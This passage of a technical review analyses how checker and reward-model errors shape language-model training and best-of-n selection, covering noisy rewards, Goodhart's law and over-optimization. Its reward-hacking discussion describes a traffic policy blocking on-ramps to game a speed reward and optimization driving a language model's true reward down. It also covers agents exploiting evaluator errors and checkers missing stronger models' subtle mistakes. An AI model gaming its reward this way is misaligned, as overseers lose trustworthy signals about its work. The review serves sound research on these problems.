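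Wilson and colleagues then measured the cosine between the corrupted update and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Even two correct updates differ in direction if they come from different prompts, so the raw cosine needs a correction. They split the prompts in half and compared the corrupted update on one half with the correct update on the other. They then divided this cosine by the square root of the product of two others, one between the corrupted updates on the two halves and one between the correct updates. The result estimates the cosine that an unlimited batch would give, though it can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

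| Share of verdicts flipped | Random flips | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips preserved the update's direction at every rate. The length rule turned the update most of the way to a right angle from the correct one at 20%, and past a right angle at 31%, so a small step along it would make correct answers less likely. The other models showed a similar contrast.

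A checker that rejects 31% of right answers and accepts 31% of wrong ones has a J of 0.38, which by Rad and colleagues' account should only slow learning. But they assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. The length rule breaks that assumption, so J no longer determines the direction of learning.

Errors that share a direction don't always do so much damage. An off-the-shelf reward model made errors that were at least as aligned across prompts as those of the length rule, yet its corrected cosine was 0.982. The floor on misdirection depends on the size of the errors as well as their alignment, and a reward model that mostly favors correct answers can have a consistent bias that is small relative to the correct signal. This is reassuring for any single step, but less so for a long run, where the same small bias might recur at every step.

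The comparison also covers only the direction of one update from the starting policy. Wilson and colleagues didn't train a policy on the length rule, but they did train one on majority votes, and the result shows that a policy can end up less accurate even when its updates point in nearly the correct direction. After 20 steps, the majority-vote update still had a cosine of 0.972 with the correct update on the same batch. But on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer over 64 samples had risen only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while a policy trained on the correct answers had reached 84.5%.

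Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap, perhaps partly because errors at different steps were slightly aligned. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for correct updates, so they accumulated a little faster than purely random errors would. Wilson and colleagues measured this alignment over only nine steps and don't claim it explains the whole gap.

### Tolerance in full training runs

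Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems while flipping rewards at random. They flipped by question, so every answer to an affected question received the wrong reward. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were flipped.

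Flipping by question makes the errors within a question identical but leaves them independent across questions. Errors of this kind should cancel, according to Wilson and colleagues' argument. At a 40% flip rate, the average signal is still 20% of its full size.

Lv and colleagues prefer another explanation. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers does some good because those answers often contain useful reasoning. Otherwise, they argue, so many mistaken rewards should have hurt performance or at least slowed improvement. This inference is doubtful because correct answers still earn more than wrong ones on average when 40% of rewards are flipped. But they have separate evidence that this model can improve without any information about correctness. When they rewarded it only for phrases such as "first, I need to", it peaked at 70.21%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of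 space to answer. Much of the gain was available without checking any answers, so the 72.02% figure is weaker evidence of noise cancelling than it appears.

The collapse at 50% is also worse than the average signal predicts. With J = 0 there is no push in any direction on average, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no change. But real updates are still noisy, and random changes to a working model are more likely to harm it than to help. The runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

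Other models tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiments when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the model's poor tolerance to weak reasoning, and note that it did worse than the Qwen models even without noise. A model that seldom finds correct answers already gets a weak signal, so the same amount of noise may overwhelm it.

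Researchers disagree about whether it's worse to flip whole questions or single answers. Lv and colleagues say that flipping single answers merely slows training. But in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarize them, flipping single answers did more harm. Flipping 10% of single answers lowered the best validation reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole questions kept it within 2 points of the clean run.

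The two teams used different algorithms, which may matter. Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network estimates the expected reward. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong produces no update, even if all the verdicts flip together. If only one of eight verdicts flips, the wrong answer marked correct gets an advantage of about 2.6 after division by the standard deviation. Single flips can therefore create noise on prompts that would otherwise contribute nothing.

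El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses from random flips. They trained several small models for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty. The table gives some of their results on MATH, the parent dataset of MATH-500, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model and test | False positive and false negative rates | J | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Loss in points |
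|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.76% | 52.56% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 74.33% | 62.21% | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.24% | 24.87% | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.69% | 34.98% | 30.7 |

The first three rows have the same J, but the losses range from negligible to more than half of the model's accuracy. The results here even reverse the pattern Lv and colleagues found, in which Qwen models tolerate noise and Llama models don't.

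El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed KL penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, and training longer does not raise it. Noise multiplies the reward signal by J but leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to dividing the penalty's weight β by J. For e = 0.3, the penalty is effectively 2.5 times as strong.

In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, training settles where the odds of a correct answer are e^(J/β) times their starting value. If the policy starts at 20% accuracy and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.25, it settles at 93% with a perfect checker (J = 1) and at 55% with J = 0.4. If β is 0.01, it settles at practically 100% in both cases. So "rate, not fate" fails under a KL penalty, because checker errors can lower the final accuracy as well as slow training, but the theorem alone doesn't imply a large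 loss.

The training setup probably also contributes. Gupta and Joshi point out that the runs lacked ratio clipping, a standard limit on how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. In a short test, restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts the false positive rate from each score and divides by J. Once training subtracts the group average, the correction only multiplies the advantages by 1/J. With the correction, the Qwen3-4B run in the table improved from 24.87% to 31.58%, so some of its loss came from a signal that was too weak relative to the penalty. Most of the loss remained, because multiplying the signal also multiplies the noise in each step.

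They then applied the same method to real reward models, whose errors had not been randomized. They estimated J at 0.46 for one reward model and 0.59 for another. Without the correction, Llama-3.2-1B reached 63.98% on GSM8K with the first and 52.52% with the second, and Qwen3-0.6B also did slightly better with the first. If only J mattered, the second should have produced the better results. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the researchers made the wrong answers for these estimates by altering numbers in correct ones, which may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes. Another is that a reward model's errors depend on the output, so an average J summarizes them poorly.

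### Random flips in preference labels

With preference data, the flips occur before policy training. If a careless rater marks the wrong answer as the winner with probability e, a true preference probability P becomes e + (1 − 2e)P in the data. As with symmetric label noise, each pair's ranking stays the same if e is below one half.

However, the gaps between scores shrink, and larger gaps shrink by a larger factor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of 2.20 and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.60. With e = 0.3, these preferences become 66% and 69.6%, and the gaps become 0.66 and 0.83. No gap can exceed 0.85, however much better one answer is. The reward model still ranks better answers higher, but its scores lose most of the difference between slightly better and far better answers. A KL penalty of fixed weight then holds the policy back more than the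 developers intended.

Flips also increase the amount of data needed. For two answers of nearly equal quality, detecting the preference takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, or 6.25 times as many for e = 0.3. With too few comparisons, some of the random mistakes become fixed errors in the fitted reward model, unlike flipped verdicts during policy training, which are drawn anew for each answer.

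Lv and colleagues ran a related experiment with 40,500 open-ended questions, each with a pair of rated answers. They trained policies on reward models of different accuracy, including versions saved early in training, rather than flipping labels. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained on an 85% accurate reward model had a net advantage (share of wins minus share of losses) of only 4% over the policy trained on a 75% accurate model, and about 25% over the policy trained on a 65% accurate model.

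This looks like the tolerance seen in mathematics, followed by a sharper drop. But the less accurate reward models also gave scores that were closer together, and Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of lower accuracy from the effect of closer scores. The mistakes also depended on the answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random flips.

### The dispute over purely random rewards

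If rewards are unrelated to correctness, J and the average update are both zero. Surprisingly, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that such rewards could still improve Qwen models' mathematics. Wilson and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for caution about their own training runs, which used a Qwen model.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers data contamination as an explanation. If a model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning, training may help it recall answers it already has. To rule out such recall, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. With random rewards, the model stayed at its original level or made small, unstable gains, which the researchers attribute to learning the answer format. Inverted rewards made its performance collapse.

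These results fit the J account, in which a policy learns to find correct answers only from rewards that favor them. They don't show that contamination caused every reported gain from random rewards, since a model can also improve by adopting a style of reasoning it had already learned, as happened when Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases. A Qwen model's improvement on a familiar benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a noisy reward contained useful information.

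## Selecting the best of many outputs by an imperfect score

Random flips mostly cancel in training because each update sums over many answers. Best-of-n sampling instead picks the single output with the highest score, so an output can win because of error as well as quality. In the simplest case, the error is fixed, independent of true quality, and equally large on average for every output. The quality lost to this error can be calculated exactly.

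### Expected quality at a given approval

Suppose that across the answers a policy might give to one prompt, true quality V and error X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Approval is U = V + X. Let

k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

and consider the quantity V − kU. Its covariance with U is var(V) − k(var(V) + var(X)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so learning an output's approval reveals nothing about V − kU, and its mean stays at zero. The expected quality of an output with approval u is therefore

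E[V | U = u] = k u = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If quality and error have equal variance, k is 0.5, and an output with an approval of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. If error has a third of the variance of quality, k is 0.75 and that output's expected quality is 2.25.

The value of k depends on both the policy and the evaluator. If all of a policy's answers to an easy question are about equally good, var(V) is small and most of the difference between their scores is error. With var(V) = 0.1 and var(X) = 1, an answer with an approval of 3 has an expected quality of only 0.27.

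### The optimizer's curse

The winner's score is too high on average even though the errors average zero, as in the earlier example of answers scored one point too high or too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. When analysts estimate the value of several options without bias and an executive picks the option with the highest estimate, the result is on average worse than that estimate.

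If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 such options, it averages about 2.

The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best one can then win without much luck. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the executive picks the best option 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These figures are from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error. The original paper had put the overestimates at 0.22 and 0.05, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported as the options move further apart.

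Their remedy, which the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values and rank the options by the resulting averages. In the normal model, that means multiplying every score by k. If k is the same for every candidate, the correction gives the developers an unbiased forecast of the winner's quality but doesn't change the winner, because the order of the scores stays the same. The winner can change if some outputs are harder to judge than others and so have larger errors.

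The correction also requires knowing how much of the variation in scores is error, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Scores have a variance of 2 if quality and error each have a variance of 1, but also if quality has a variance of 2 and there is no error.

### Best-of-n with equally large quality and error

Let V and X both be standard normal, so approval has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The winner's approval therefore averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55, and its quality averages half of that, 1.77. The table extends the calculation and compares it with selection by a perfect evaluator.

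| Candidates (n) | Winner's approval | Winner's quality | Winner's quality with a perfect evaluator | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 8.21 |

With this kind of error, quality keeps rising as n grows, though less efficiently than with a perfect evaluator. The gap between approval and quality also widens, which somebody who tracks only the gap may mistake for over-optimization. A perfect evaluator needs about 16 candidates to reach the quality that this one reaches with 100, and about 56 to match it at 1,000.

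The last column uses the formula for best-of-n given earlier, which can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by approval. Let t be the share of outputs that score below a given output. For a single random draw, t is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n tⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n tⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since log t averages −1/n, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation uses only ranks, so the divergence measures how strongly developers selected and is the same at a given n for a perfect evaluator as for a useless one.

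Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound for language models, although researchers had long treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large n becomes, the selected policy can at most give the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. The same ceiling applies to long outputs if a pass/fail checker passes half of them and ties are broken at random. The formula is accurate when the scores differ and the same output rarely appears twice among the n draws, which is usually true of long free-form answers scored by a reward model but not of multiple-choice answers.

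### What repeated ratings can and cannot change

Suppose the error has a fixed part with variance f and a fresh part with variance e. Averaging m ratings of every candidate leaves an error variance of f + e/m. The next table gives the winner's expected quality for n = 100 when quality and the error of a single rating each have a variance of 1.

| Ratings per candidate | All error fresh | Half fresh, half fixed | All error fixed |
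|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 2.03 | 1.77 |
| No limit | 2.51 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

The three cases are indistinguishable when each candidate is rated once, but they differ in how best to use a limited number of ratings. If all the error is drawn afresh for each rating, rating 100 candidates four times each gives a better result than rating 400 candidates once each, which would give a quality of about 2.10. If all the error is fixed across ratings of the same candidate, rating 400 candidates once each is better.

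Fixed error does not affect selection when it is the same for every answer to a prompt. If a reward model gives every answer to medical questions two extra points, the same answer still wins on each question. Such an error also cancels in GRPO and in the Bradley–Terry model. An evaluator can therefore look inaccurate when researchers compare its scores across prompts and still select well within each prompt. The selection formula uses the variances among answers to the same prompt. The extra points would matter if developers selected across prompts, for example by keeping the highest-scoring tenth of a whole dataset for further training.

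### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy weakens its statistical relationship with the goal. The calculation covers one of them.

The calculation is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normal noise, and they regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that it seems the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both views are right in a sense, because Bayes' rule removes the overestimate but can't recover the quality lost to noisy selection. In the example with 100 candidates,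 that loss is the difference between 2.51 and 1.77.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a range where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is an oversimplified model, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that curves outside the observed range. Another is a real change in how the system behaves. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

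*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

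*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent favors outcomes in which its goal multiplied by the regulator's error X is large. Over all outcomes, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal, because X is negative as often as it is positive. But once the regulator selects for high approval, most of the remaining errors are positive, so outcomes with a large product tend to serve the agent's goal. In the best-of-100 example, the winner's error averages +1.77, so the developers' selection helps an agent that can attach its aims to overscored outputs. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their measured curves might not hold for models that could use them.

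### When more optimization lowers quality

Regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't explain over-optimization, because expected quality rises in a straight line with approval. Correlation between quality and error doesn't change this, as long as the two are jointly normal. Expected quality is then still a straight line in approval, with slope

(var(V) + cov(V, X)) / var(U)

If high-quality outputs tend to have sufficiently negative errors, the slope is negative, but then quality falls from the start, and nobody would have adopted such an evaluator. For quality to rise at first and fall later, the relationship between approval and quality has to change as approval increases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors with heavy enough tails can cause this change even if they are independent of quality. Another explanation is a trade-off in which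 outputs can gain approval only by giving up quality that the evaluator doesn't count.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes people value and a limit on how much of them can exist together. A machine optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. In the paper's example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

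Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, and none can fall below zero. True utility is 18.8. The first gains in revenue and engagement, the two attributes the proxy counts, are worthwhile because these are scarce and the others plentiful. Utility peaks at 20, when all four reach 5. Further optimization shifts attention away from diversity and well-being until they reach zero, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each. The proxy has then risen from 6 to 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start. The error, approval minus true quality, is minus the sum of the two uncounted attributes. It rises from −12.8 to zero as they disappear, so past the peak the error rises because quality is falling.

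The general theorem is much stronger than the example. It states that the optimizer will eventually push true utility below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out. It relies on these assumptions:

- Utility strictly increases with every attribute, and the proxy increases with every attribute it counts but ignores at least one completely.
- The attributes compete for a shared resource, so that beyond some point raising one means lowering another.
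- The states that are both possible and at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The optimizer eventually gets as close as possible to the highest attainable proxy value.

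The assumption that the proxy completely ignores an attribute is the hardest to apply to human raters, who usually give some weight to whatever they notice. In the recommender example, suppose the proxy gives diversity and well-being a tenth of their proper weight. Full optimization ends at a utility of 15.5, well below the start. With half their proper weight, it ends at 19.0, below the peak of 20 but slightly above the start. Giving these attributes some weight therefore limits the loss but doesn't prevent over-optimization. Limiting the length of a chatbot's answers creates a similar constraint, since space used for a confident summary isn't available for caveats.

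Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss disappears if the machine holds the attributes the proxy omits constant, or if people keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever they currently value most, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough and wastes no resources. Both remedies are demanding, and the first is difficult to apply to an attribute nobody has thought to list.

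Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that approval and true quality have a positive correlation r across the starting policy's behavior. They don't assume a shared resource. They say reward hacking has occurred if optimizing approval leaves true quality below the starting policy's level. This is a stricter test than over-optimization. The recommender whose true quality peaks at 20 and ends at 19.0 is over-optimized, but it hasn't hacked its reward, because it started at 18.8.

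One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which designers want shorter commutes but reward average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. A policy trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps with its cars, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in normal driving contained no information about it.

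They also prove a limit on the damage. Rescale approval and quality to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, and call them u and v. Then u equals r·v plus √(1 − r²)·w, where w is a leftover error that is uncorrelated with v and also has standard deviation 1. A new policy can raise the average of w by at most √χ², where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) is the average of π/π₀ under the new policy, minus 1. Whatever part of the gain in approval w can't account for must come from quality, so

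gain in v ≥ (gain in u − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

In best-of-n, a correlation alone guarantees little. In the example with equally large quality and error, r is 0.71, and χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which follows from a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). The lower bound on the gain in quality is positive up to n = 12 and negative from n = 13. At n = 100, approval has gained 2.51 standard deviations, but the leftover error could in principle account for up to 4.96. With independent normal error, quality gains 1.77. The bound is much lower because it covers every error with the same correlation, including errors concentrated on the outputs that selection favors.

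Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, and unrestricted optimization pushed the true reward below its starting level. In the language-model environment, where a larger reward model's score served as the true reward, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose to 16.81 with a penalty on KL divergence and to 16.94 with a penalty on χ² divergence, which more heavily punishes outputs that were rare under the starting policy. They chose several of the environments because earlier researchers had already found reward hacking there, so the experiments show that a correlation can fail under optimization but don't measure how often it does.

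## Errors that grow with the difficulty of judging

The calculations for best-of-n sampling assumed that the evaluator's errors are about equally large for every output. Real evaluators judge some outputs much more accurately than others. A rater can confirm a date in seconds but may have no way to tell whether an economic forecast is sound. When errors differ in size, selecting for high scores favors the outputs that the evaluator judges least accurately. Quality can then fall even if the errors average zero on every kind of output.

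### A worked example with two kinds of answer

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a standard normal distribution. Nine answers in ten are easy to check, and the evaluator's error on them has a standard deviation of 0.2. The rest are hard to check, and the error on them has a standard deviation of 2.0. Both kinds are equally good on average, and the errors on both are normal with mean zero and independent of quality.

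If we keep only answers with an approval above 3, 0.16% of easy answers and 9.0% of hard ones pass. Hard answers pass more often because they can do so by luck, while an easy answer needs a quality close to 3. Out of 10,000 answers, about 15 easy ones and 90 hard ones pass, so 86% of the selected answers are hard to check. Expected quality is k times approval, as before, but k is now 0.96 for easy answers and 0.2 for hard ones. The selected easy answers therefore have a mean quality of 3.17 and the hard ones 0.81, for an overall mean of 1.14.

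The table repeats this for other thresholds. Its last column shows the results if every answer had the same error variance, equal to the average in the example (0.436).

| Approval above | Share of all answers | Hard-to-check share | Mean quality | Mean quality with equal error variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 45% | 1.55 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 86% | 1.14 | 2.36 |
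| 4 | 0.37% | 99% | 1.01 | 3.00 |

Mean quality peaks at about 1.56 when the threshold is near 1.85, then falls to about 1.00 when the threshold is near 3.75. Above that threshold, nearly every selected answer is hard to check, and mean quality rises again by roughly a fifth of a point for each point of approval. It doesn't return to its peak until the threshold reaches about 7.2, which only one answer in 16,000 exceeds.

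So unbiased, normally distributed errors can produce over-optimization. The unequal variances are responsible, since quality rises steadily without them (last column). The earlier result that expected quality is linear in approval required the two to be jointly normal. Here they are jointly normal within each kind of answer but not in the mixture. The odds that an answer with approval u is hard to check are about 0.05 × e^(0.38u²), so they start small and pass 1 at u = 2.8. The errors aren't heavy-tailed, because their extremes become rare as fast as those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.

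This evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.83 with true quality across all answers, so a developer who looked only at the average would see little wrong.

### Hard prompts and hard-to-check answers

In the example, the difficulty of judging depends on the answer, so selection can favor answers that are hard to judge. Difficulty can also come from the prompt, as when every answer to a question about an unsolved problem is hard to judge. This does less harm, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts and best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt.

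To show how much smaller, the next example keeps the same proportions, but one *prompt* in ten is hard and all of its answers have an error standard deviation of 2.0. The table gives the winner's expected quality, averaged over prompts.

| Candidates (n) | Difficulty belongs to the prompt | Difficulty belongs to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

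When the difficulty of judging depends only on the prompt, selection works poorly on hard prompts, though it never makes their answers worse, and it works well on the others. If difficulty also depends on the answer, a few hard-to-check candidates can make selection unreliable on every prompt.

Hard prompts do more damage if developers keep drawing answers until one passes a test. Those prompts then get most of the draws, and right answers to them are so rare that another draw may be more likely to produce a wrong answer that passes than a right one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this trade-off for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on programming problems with imperfect tests. If wrong programs that pass are penalized, the best number of attempts is three or fewer, even if computation is free.

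Hard prompts also make errors correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with eight answers per prompt in which a checker's failures on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though the answers' shared difficulty may explain part of that.

Training can change how often a policy gives answers that are hard to check. Asked why a medieval army lost a battle, the policy can cite a flooded river, which a rater can look up, or offer a theory about the commander's state of mind, which is harder to check. Evaluator errors that are drawn anew for each judgment and average zero don't systematically reward the theory. But if the evaluator makes the same error every time it judges a given answer, training can reinforce the particular theories it overrates.

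Even then, the result can differ from that of best-of-n. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Because quality and error are independent in the example, this factor splits into one part for quality and one for error, and mean quality is 1/β. Mean quality therefore keeps rising as the penalty weakens. But the share of hard-to-check answers also grows, from 45% of the policy's output at β = 1 to 99.7% at β = 0.5. This shift uses up divergence, so reaching a mean quality of 1 takes 1.8 nats instead of the 0.5 it would take with a perfect evaluator. The policy no longer escapes over-optimization if the hard-to-check answers are also worse, or if the errors have heavier tails.

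### Evidence from language-model checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how a checker's errors depend on the problem and on the model that answered it. They had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge one another's answers without an answer key. They defined a problem's difficulty as the models' average failure rate when each model attempted it 64 times.

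Harder problems mainly made the checkers reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi's reported rejection rates of 49.0% and 0.6% come from this work. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they would reject a right answer when their own was wrong. In an analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

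This method can do worse than guessing. On a question with three options, a checker that always picks a wrong option will reject every right answer and accept any wrong answer that matches its own. If half of the wrong answers match, the average of its accuracies on right and wrong answers is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance accuracy on the hardest verbal reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

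How often checkers caught wrong answers depended much more on which model had written the answer than on the difficulty of the problem, with which it showed no clear trend. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't merely due to the stronger model's mistakes coming from harder problems.

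Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves, get simple arithmetic wrong or fail to give a final answer. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. In an analysis of 98,782 wrong answers, obvious errors became less common as models became more capable, which supports this explanation.

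The drop from 68% to 17% makes a large difference to training. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers from both models. Its Youden index J, which sets the strength of the learning signal when errors are random, is then 0.58 for the weaker model and 0.07 for the stronger one. If the weaker model is right 40% of the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises the share that are right to 65%. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, the same filter raises that share to only 81%.

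Across all problems, models that solved more also judged better, but on hard mathematics problems accuracy leveled off at around 65% as checkers became more capable. Two checkers that wrote out much longer reasoning caught more wrong answers on easy problems than on hard ones, so for them both kinds of error grew with difficulty. Like the other checkers, they caught fewer mistakes when stronger models made them.

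How hard an answer is to check can depend on the evaluator as well as the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models gain more from a checker in a different model family than from checking their own work, and that mathematical and logical tasks are the easiest to verify.

These are comparisons between different models, and most of them date from 2024 or 2025. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured whether the same decline occurs as a single policy improves against a checker of this kind. They cite a related result from training on medical questions, where a judge marked answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

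All of this evidence concerns language models, and the error rates don't apply to people. It's plausible that a person with ten minutes to check a program also catches a crash more often than a case the program fails to handle.

### Is checking easier than solving?

A common reason for optimism is that checking an answer should be easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. If this were true of most tasks, an evaluator could stay accurate while judging a policy more capable than itself.

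Experiments conflict on whether models are better at judging solutions than at writing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then judge their own steps, with human annotators deciding which steps were right. The share of steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models were often less accurate at judging answers than at producing them in multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

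The result from *Hard2Verify* uses a fairly low standard. A model that approved all of its own steps would judge correctly exactly as often as it had written correctly. To beat that rate, the model only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones, which is well short of judging its own work reliably.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) takes a middle position. Some false claims break a rule of grammar or arithmetic and are easy to catch, while others take about as much expertise to detect as to answer the question correctly. It cites a classical bound, due to Le Cam, on how well any checker can do. If valid and invalid answers are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

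(1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of answer have identical distributions to 1 when they never overlap. At TV = 0.2, even the best checker is wrong 40% of the time.

The bound is informative when applied to what an evaluator notices, such as tone, layout and the two or three steps it checks. For a judge with unlimited time, the bound is zero, because right and wrong answers to a mathematics problem are never identical and TV is therefore 1. As a policy's mistakes become less obvious, right and wrong answers look more alike in what the evaluator notices, and its lowest possible error rate rises.

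### How a checker's errors cap resampling

The highest-scoring answers matter most under strong selection, so an evaluator's average accuracy can be misleading. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out which property of the evaluator matters instead. They consider a single question with right and wrong answers and an evaluator that scores each answer. They study two ways of selecting an answer, best-of-n and rejection sampling. Rejection sampling draws answers until one scores above a chosen threshold.

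If the policy is right with probability π, and the checker accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, the accuracy of accepted answers is

Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

On average, it takes 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)) draws to get one. Raising the threshold lowers both T and F. The graph of T against F over all thresholds is the checker's *ROC curve*, and Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy depends only on this curve and π. With enough computation, both methods approach the same limit,

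sπ / (sπ + 1 − π)

where s is the slope of the curve at F = 0. In other words, s is how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. With π = 20%, accuracy can't exceed 71% if s is 10, or 50% if s is 4. It can reach 100% only if some right answers outscore every wrong one or if s grows without limit.

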